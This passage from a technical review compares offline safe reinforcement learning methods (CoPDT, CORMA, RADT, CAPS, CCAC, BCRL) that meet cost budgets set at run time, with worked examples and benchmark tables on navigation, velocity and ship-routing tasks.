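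The choice of quantile also affects how much the policy relies on luck. In the earlier example with risky action A and safe action B, two thirds of the zero-cost recordings earned 5 (from B) and one third earned 10 (from A). A generator that had learned these frequencies exactly would request 10 at a high quantile, and the policy would always take A, at an average cost of 10. At the median, the generator would request 5, and the policy would take B at no cost.

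How cautious CoPDT is depends on the quantile because, unlike SaFormer, it does not check the cost of each action with a critic. Xue and colleagues usually keep $\beta_{\text{start}}$ at 0.99 and adjust $\beta_{\text{end}}$ if the policy is unsafe or too conservative. This does not change the model's weights, but someone has to run the policy to find out whether an adjustment is needed.

On the easier point-button task, CoPDT met all ten budgets in a sweep, and its cost fell as the budget tightened. *Certified Safety Curation* had found that lowering CDT's cost target alone did not make such tasks safe, so it seems the requested return must be lowered too. But CoPDT earned much less reward than CDT on this task. In the main results, its normalized reward was 0.05, compared with 0.54 for CDT, whose cost was 5.16 times the budget.

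### CoPDT on 26 tasks

The main experiments use 16 navigation tasks and 10 velocity tasks from DSRL, with budgets of 10, 20, 40 and 80. In the first setting, each method trains a separate model for each task, and in the second, one model handles all 26. MTCDT is a CDT trained on all tasks together, and Prompt-CDT adds excerpts of expert trajectories. LSPC is the method from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach*. The counts include averages of exactly 1.00.

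| Setting | Method | Tasks within budget | Average reward | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training per task | CPQ | 7 of 26 | 0.19 | 3.54 |
| | CDT | 7 of 26 | 0.56 | 2.19 |
| | LSPC | 14 of 26 | 0.42 | 1.88 |
| | FISOR | 16 of 26 | 0.36 | 1.37 |
| | CoPDT | 16 of 26 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| One model for all tasks | MTCDT | 5 of 26 | 0.57 | 4.20 |
| | Prompt-CDT | 7 of 26 | 0.58 | 4.38 |
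| | CoPDT | 16 of 26 | 0.38 | 1.45 |

CoPDT meets the budget on more than twice as many tasks as the other transformers, as the paper claims. But it exceeds the budget on ten tasks, its average cost is well above 1, and it earns about a third less reward than the other transformers. As in earlier tests, averaging over budgets may hide some violations.

In the velocity tasks, each robot appears in two versions, V0 and V1, with different speed limits. MTCDT has no means of identifying the task. On Walker2d, its normalized cost was 0.26 on V1 but 24.51 on V0, where its reward of 1.25 exceeded the best in the data. This would be expected if it ran at the speed V1 allows in both versions. CoPDT reduced the V0 cost to 4.44, which is still far over budget. On HalfCheetah V0, it reduced the cost from 14.71 to 0.36. But on the two ant tasks, CoPDT's costs were 4.89 and 3.42, higher than MTCDT's 1.40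 and 0.88. CoPDT met the budget on only 4 of the 10 velocity tasks, compared with 12 of the 16 navigation tasks.

Xue and colleagues then tested CoPDT on three types of robot with speed limits absent from training. Changing the limit changes the cost function, so this counts as a new constraint, though a mild one because the rule still concerns speed. Without further training, CoPDT was safer on average than Prompt-CDT but noticeably worse than policies trained on data for the new limit. On a new hopper task, fine-tuning on ten expert trajectories recorded at a budget of 10 gave better reward and cost than training from scratch on the same ten. Like Safe-CDT's transfer between environments, this involves a small amount of retraining, and someone must first demonstrate the new rule.

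Diffusion models can use prompts in a similar way. In *CDCP* (2026), Guan, Zhang and colleagues combine contextual prompts with a conditional diffusion model for several tasks and report that it meets different cost limits without further training.

### CORMA: several budgets at once

CoPDT takes one budget at a time, though it can infer which constraint the budget applies to. *CORMA* gives the policy a separate budget $\kappa^i$ for each of $N$ constraints. Its easier tasks limit speeding and either collisions or boundary crossings. Its harder tasks add a third constraint against moving too slowly, so a robot can no longer stay safe by creeping along.

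CORMA replaces the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the sequence and updates it with each new token instead of comparing every token with all earlier ones. The update depends on the token, so the network can learn what to keep and what to discard. Computation grows linearly with sequence length rather than quadratically, which helps when there are several constraints because each one adds a CTG token to every step. Going from one constraint to three raises the number of tokens per step from four to six, so attention over the same history compares 2.25 times as many pairs.

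As in CoPDT, the user supplies no return request. The system generates one at each step:

1. Each constraint has its own "expert", a small Mamba network that predicts a normal distribution for the RTG from the recent history and that constraint's CTG alone. Its training data are the recordings in the cheaper half for that constraint, and among those only the fifth with the highest returns.
2. A router receives the current state and the remaining fraction of each budget, and assigns weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1.
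3. The system multiplies the experts' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, and draws the RTG from the result.
4. The action network receives this RTG with all the CTGs and outputs an action.

If expert $i$ predicts mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the combined distribution is again normal, with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

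Suppose the collision expert predicts a return of 60 with a variance of 25, the speed expert predicts 80 with a variance of 100, and the weights are equal. The combined mean is 64, closer to the collision expert's prediction because that prediction has the lower variance.

The target return is a weighted average of the predictions, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. But the return that is realistic under all the constraints together may be lower than under any one of them. If a return of 60 is realistic while avoiding collisions and 80 while keeping to the speed limits, only 50 might be realistic while doing both, and CORMA would still set a target of about 64. The action network also receives the CTGs and may compensate, but the combination rule does not ensure that the target is feasible.

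### What CORMA's tests cover

The first two columns of the table below cover ball, car and drone circle tasks with five budget combinations each, all present in the training data. A setting counts as a success if its highest normalized cost is at most 1. CORDT is CORMA with a transformer as its action network, and CAPS and CCAC are value-based methods that accept a budget at run time. The CDT and CoPDT entries use versions adapted to several constraints.

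| Method | Two constraints | Three constraints | New budget combinations | No jointly safe recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 9 of 9 | 12 of 12 |
| CORDT | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 12 |
| CDT | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 12 |
| CoPDT | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | not tested | not tested |
| CAPS | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 | not tested | not tested |
| CCAC | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 | not tested | not tested |

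With two constraints, the value-based methods do as well as CORMA, and CORMA does better only with three. CORMA's four failures are small, with a highest normalized cost of 1.09. Its successes are also narrow, with all costs on the nine new combinations between 0.94 and 0.99, and the results table does not include the spread across training runs.

The new combinations are also very close to familiar ones. *CORMA* measures the distance as the root mean square of the relative changes in the budgets, and those nine tests stay within 5 per cent. If the training data contained a budget of 20 for each of three constraints, a typical test would use 21, 19 and 20, a distance of about 4 per cent. Further tests on the drone task use shifts of 10 to 15 per cent, which the paper calls "severe". CORMA stayed within every budget there as well, but these shifts are small compared with tests of CDT in other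 papers, where the budgets differ by factors of two. The tests also change the individual budgets, so they don't separate the effect of a new combination from the effect of new values. To isolate the combination, one could train on the budget pairs (10, 40) and (40, 10), then test on (10, 10).

The last column comes closer to that. Before training, the authors deleted every recording that met all the target budgets, so the policy had no complete safe trajectory to imitate. CORMA still met the budgets on all 12 tasks, with the same average reward as CDT. This is the paper's best evidence that CORMA can combine partial examples. The difficulty of the test depends on which recordings remained, since one that narrowly exceeded a single budget would still be a useful example to imitate.

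The comparison between CORMA and CORDT may favor Mamba because of the history length. CORMA uses 50 steps. In a separate experiment on three tasks, Mamba's normalized cost was lowest at that length, at 0.94, while the transformer's was lowest with 30 steps, at 1.15, and rose to 1.93 with 50. If CORDT also used 50 steps, it was at a disadvantage. CORMA's speed advantage is clearer. It takes 0.005 seconds per action, compared with 0.010 for CORDT and 0.008 for CDT.

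CORMA has no way to accept a new constraint. To include a fourth constraint, the designer would have to add another CTG input and another expert, and retrain the action network and the router.

### Regions to avoid

A user can also describe a constraint directly. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) presents RADT, a decision transformer whose prompt contains a goal and any number of regions to avoid. One token encodes each region's position and size. Earlier methods of this kind fixed the number of regions in the state vector and their size in the cost function, so adding or enlarging a region required retraining.

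RADT needs no reward or cost labels, and its recordings can come from a policy that moves at random. Training treats the last state of each recording as the goal and makes two copies of the recording, with identical states and actions. One copy lists regions that the trajectory missed, with a success marker of 1, and the other lists regions that it entered, with a marker of 0. The model thus learns from the same movement both how to avoid some regions and how to enter others. At run time, the marker is always 1.

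Li and Zitnik tested RADT on 17 tasks with a robot arm, a maze and a simulation of cell reprogramming. In the simulation, the regions are undesirable intermediate cell states. On 12 configurations with unseen numbers or sizes of regions, RADT outperformed three existing methods that had been retrained for each configuration. In one of these configurations, its normalized cost was 35.7 per cent lower than that of the best retrained method. RADT therefore generalized to new constraints within its domain without retraining or a demonstration.

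A region specifies where the danger is, which a cost total cannot do. A CTG of 10 does not distinguish ten steps in a puddle from ten steps beside a playground, and it does not reflect a new obstacle unless the state includes it. However, RADT's marker covers the whole trajectory, so entering a corner of a region for one step counts as failure, just as crossing the middle does. The user cannot permit ten steps inside a region, or twice as many in one region as in another. Regions also describe single states, so they cannot limit a quantity that accumulates over a trip, such as fuel use or joint torque, unless the state includes a running total.

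## Value-based methods that also accept a budget at run time

Value-based methods estimate how much reward and cost will follow each action. Most of them fix the cost limit during training, but since 2024 several groups have developed versions that accept a budget at run time. If these versions stay within a budget as reliably as transformers and diffusion planners do, the need for an adjustable budget is not by itself a reason to choose a sequence model.

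### CAPS: a filter over several policies

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train several policies on the same recordings. One maximizes reward and ignores cost, one minimizes cost and ignores reward, and any others use a weighted mix of the two. Their system, CAPS, also keeps two value functions. $Q_R(s,a)$ estimates the future reward if the reward-maximizing policy takes over after action $a$, and $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the future cost if the cautious policy does. Each step then goes as follows:

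1. Every policy proposes an action.
2. The system discards each action for which the cost so far plus $Q_C$ exceeds the budget.
3. It executes the remaining action with the highest $Q_R$.
4. If no action remains, it executes the one with the lowest $Q_C$.

Suppose the budget is 20 and the vehicle has already incurred a cost of 12. The estimates are invented.

| Policy | $Q_R$ | $Q_C$ | Cost so far plus $Q_C$ | Within 20? |
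|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 9 | 21 | No |
| Intermediate | 33 | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Cautious | 25 | 5 | 17 | Yes |

CAPS executes the intermediate action. With a budget of 40, it would choose the fast one. If the vehicle had already incurred a cost of 16, no action would fit the remaining budget, and CAPS would fall back on the cautious one. An error of 2 in one estimate can change the choice. If $Q_C$ for the fast action were 7 instead of 9, CAPS would execute that action.

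The budget appears only in the comparison in step 2. No network takes it as an input, so a budget of 27 is no harder than one of 20, and the operator can change it during a trip. However, the filter only checks whether the vehicle could still finish within budget by driving cautiously from now on, so the vehicle may use up most of its budget early and crawl through the rest of the trip.

Value estimates average over random outcomes, which protects CAPS from the luck problem described earlier. For the risky action A in that example, an accurate $Q_C$ is 10, so CAPS discards A under a budget of 5 and takes the safe action B.

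They can also stitch. The better of two CAPS versions on the standard protocol uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the value of a state only from actions recorded there. It weights errors unequally:

$$L(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbb I[u<0]\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q_C(s,a)-V_C(s).$$

For cost, a $\tau$ below 0.5 pulls the state's value $V_C$ toward the lowest cost among the recorded actions. At the bridge in the earlier example, speeding has a cost of 20 and safe driving has a cost of 3. If both are equally common and $\tau$ is 0.1, $V_C$ is $0.9\times3+0.1\times20=4.7$. The careful drive from the depot to the bridge adds 2, so the estimated total is 6.7. CAPS could therefore accept that start under a budget of 10, although every recorded trip that began that way had a total cost of 22.

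Chemingui and colleagues prove that, with perfect cost estimates, the expected cost of an episode of $T$ steps satisfies

$$J_C\le\max\big(\kappa,\,V_C(s_0)\big)+T\epsilon .$$

Here $V_C(s_0)$ is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from the start, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in lowest expected cost between states that the same action can lead to. In a deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero, and CAPS meets any achievable budget. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 300 steps, the bound allows an extra 30 units of cost.

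### CAPS against CDT, one budget at a time

Under the usual DSRL protocol, which averages over three budgets, CAPS stayed within the limit on 34 of 38 tasks with IQL and on 30 with a soft actor-critic plus imitation (SAC+BC). The paper reports 19 for CDT, though its printed values give 18.

Chemingui and colleagues also counted safe tasks at individual budgets:

| Budget (SafetyGymnasium / other tasks) | CAPS, IQL | CAPS, SAC+BC | CDT |
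|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 (tightest in the usual protocol) | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 / 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 / 20 (middle) | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 / 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 80 / 40 (loosest) | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Both versions of CAPS beat CDT at every budget. The table also shows that averages hide violations, since CAPS with IQL must fail at the tightest standard budget on at least six of the 34 tasks it passes on average. CAPS gives up reward for safety on the SafetyGymnasium tasks, where it averages 0.36 and CDT 0.54, but the two earn almost the same reward on the driving tasks.

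The fallback probably explains part of the decline at tight budgets. All the policies share most of one network, which raises the cautious policy's reward but also its cost. On the easier car-goal task, the cautious policy alone incurred a cost of about 15, so CAPS can't meet a budget of 10 by falling back on it. Chen and colleagues measured a cost of 15.1 for CAPS on this task at that budget.

### CCAC and C2IQL: the budget as an input

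*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCAC, which gives the remaining budget to the policy and to both value networks. In the training data, this budget is the same number as CDT's cost-to-go, but CCAC's training loss treats it as an upper limit, so the policy learns to maximize estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within the budget, for every budget in the data.

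CCAC trains a generator that produces extra state-action pairs and a classifier that marks as unsafe the pairs that would exceed a given budget. The cost network then learns to assign high costs to the marked pairs. If a recorded trajectory accumulates a cost of 12 after some step, that step counts as within budget when the randomly drawn budget is 20 and over budget when it is 10.

These labels depend on what the recorded driver did afterward. Every careful drive from the depot led to speeding, so at a budget of 10 the classifier would learn to label the careful start unsafe. That hinders the stitching that a value-based method should allow. The classifier could also accept a reckless action that usually turned out well in the data.

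Guo and colleagues report that CCAC outperforms earlier methods "by a large margin" in both safety and reward. Two other groups later tested it and got much less favorable results, which are compared below.

Value-based methods usually discount future costs, while DSRL limits the undiscounted total. This mismatch also affects TREBI. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses it with a model that reconstructs undiscounted costs from discounted values. The method extends IQL to constrained problems, which lets it avoid estimating values for actions outside the data, and it takes the cost limit as an input. *C2IQL* claims higher rewards than its baselines while staying within different cost limits on DSRL. Neither of the later comparisons includes it.

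### BCRL: which states are still affordable

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) introduces BCRL, which first learns the lowest future cost achievable from each state, $V_C(s)$, ignoring reward. A state is safe for a remaining budget $\delta$ if $V_C(s)\le\delta$, and an action is safe if $Q_C(s,a)\le\delta$. BCRL then trains a reward-seeking policy that takes $\delta$ as an input.

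During training, BCRL gives each recorded step a random budget between $Q_C(s,a)$ and the maximum possible cost. A step with an estimated cost of 5 can serve as an example for a budget of 6, 27 or 80, but not for 4. Unlike B2R, BCRL relabels single steps and discards no data. At run time, it relies on the policy to imitate actions that fit the budget and, unlike CAPS, has no explicit way to reject an action.

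Randomness makes it harder to keep track of the budget. Suppose a car has 6 units left and takes an action with no immediate cost. The road ahead then turns out to be clear, with a lowest future cost of 0, or blocked, with a lowest future cost of 10, each with probability one half. The action's $Q_C$ is 5, so it looks affordable. But if the road is blocked, 6 units are not enough. BCRL's "soft" update therefore changes the remaining budget according to how chance turned out:

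$$\delta'=V_C(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, the two ways of tracking give:

| Road | Lowest future cost | Budget left by subtraction | Budget left by soft update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Blocked | 10 | 6 | 11 |

A car that uses its full allowance incurs a cost of 6 or 10 under subtraction, for an average of 8. Under the soft update it incurs 1 or 11, for an average of 6. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, with exact cost values, any policy restricted to safe actions under this update keeps its expected discounted cost within the budget. This guarantee covers only the average over trips, so it doesn't suit an operator who wants a cost of at most 6 on every trip, since the car can receive an allowance of 11 after bad luck.

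An experiment compared BCRL with an exact solver's optimal policy in a grid world where moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. At two budgets, BCRL met the cost limit whenever any policy could. It earned slightly less reward than the optimal policy, and the gap closed as the moves became less random.

On DSRL, BCRL's average normalized cost was at most 1 on all 38 tasks. The main results use the soft update for SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym and plain subtraction for the driving tasks. But in the appendix, plain subtraction also keeps the average at or below 1 on all 38, so the benchmark provides no evidence that the soft update is needed for safety. Individual results also vary widely. On the easier point-button task, the normalized cost averages 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs can't be negative, some results behind that average must have been more than five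 times the budget.

### Ships in the Singapore Strait

BCRL's test on real data uses about two years of ship movements. A simulated vessel must reach its destination while surrounding ships follow their recorded routes, and coming within 555 meters of another vessel incurs a cost of 1. The test covers the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with three seeds and 100 episodes each.

| Policy | Close-encounter rate | Reached destination | Average speed (m/s) |
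|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 4.4 |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 3.7 |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 5.7 |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 21.4 |

Among the learned policies, BCRL reached its destination most often, but CAPS had fewer close encounters. CCAC had the fewest of all, but it traveled at almost five times the captains' speed and never reached its destination. The surrounding ships cannot react to the simulated vessel, which probably affects the encounter rates. The published comparison includes neither CDT nor a range of budgets, so it is better evidence about learning to navigate from real data than about following a budget.

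### Where the tests agree and where they conflict

The table below gives the number of DSRL tasks, out of 38, on which each method was safe. The counts for Brahmanage and Kumar come from their individual results.

| Source | Budgets | CDT | CAPS, IQL | CCAC | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemingui and colleagues | Average of three | 19 | 34 | not tested | not tested |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | Average of three | 21 | 34 | 22 | 38 |
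| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 16 | 21 | 20 | not tested |

Brahmanage and Kumar's results for CAPS are close to the original ones, with violations on the same four tasks. Chen and colleagues' total of 21 is also plausible, because a budget of 10 on every task lies between the two tightest settings in Chemingui and colleagues' table, where CAPS was safe on 18 and 28 tasks.

Individual results are harder to reconcile. On the drone-running task, Chen and colleagues report a normalized cost of 13.57 for CAPS at a budget of 10. That budget is one of the three in the usual average, so the average would have to be at least 4.5, but the other two papers report 2.19 and 2.91. For CCAC on the car-running task, one reported cost is 18.13 at a budget of 10, while another is an average of 0.68 over budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The papers must have used different training or settings.

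CDT's reported results also conflict. On medium-difficulty roads with dense traffic, its average cost is 0.29 in Chemingui and colleagues' table and 2.41 in Brahmanage and Kumar's. Brahmanage and Kumar's table has the same simulator averages for CDT as the B2R comparison, so it probably reuses results from an earlier benchmark run.

CCAC performs worse than its totals suggest in both tables. Nine of its safe tasks in each table are the driving tasks, where its reward is always slightly negative, so the car apparently makes almost no progress. CCAC stays within the limit on only two of the 16 navigation tasks in each table.

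### Cost estimates or coverage

These results show that budget adaptation doesn't require a sequence model or a diffusion planner. CAPS adapts with a single comparison outside its networks, and it is safe on more tasks than CDT in all three sets of tests. BCRL trains within minutes on one graphics card, while its paper reports two to three hours for the baselines. But the evidence for value-based methods is weaker at tight budgets. At a budget of 10, the diffusion planner SDGD was safe on 36 tasks and CAPS on 21, and BCRL has no published result on all 38 tasks at that budget.

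The value-based methods depend on the absolute accuracy of their cost estimates. Chemingui and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing CAPS's value functions with separate estimates for each policy, learned from the same data. The new cost estimates exceeded the limit so often that CAPS kept falling back on the cautious action and earned little reward. Performance hardly changed when they replaced only the reward estimates, which just have to rank the actions.

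Conditioned models mostly avoid such estimates, although RCDT and SaFormer use them in part. But conditioned models need recordings that combine the requested return and cost. A value-based method can assemble a safe trip from separate pieces, but it needs data on each piece, and its cost estimate can be badly wrong in an unfamiliar state.

Value estimates may work less well with several limits at once. BCRL's proposed extension accepts a state if the lowest achievable cost for each constraint is within that constraint's budget. But each of those costs may require a different policy. If a car is penalized for both speeding and driving too slowly, it can avoid the first penalty by crawling and the second by racing, so both lowest costs may be zero even if no single way of driving achieves both. This may be why CAPS and CCAC matched CORMA with two constraints but fell well behind it with three.
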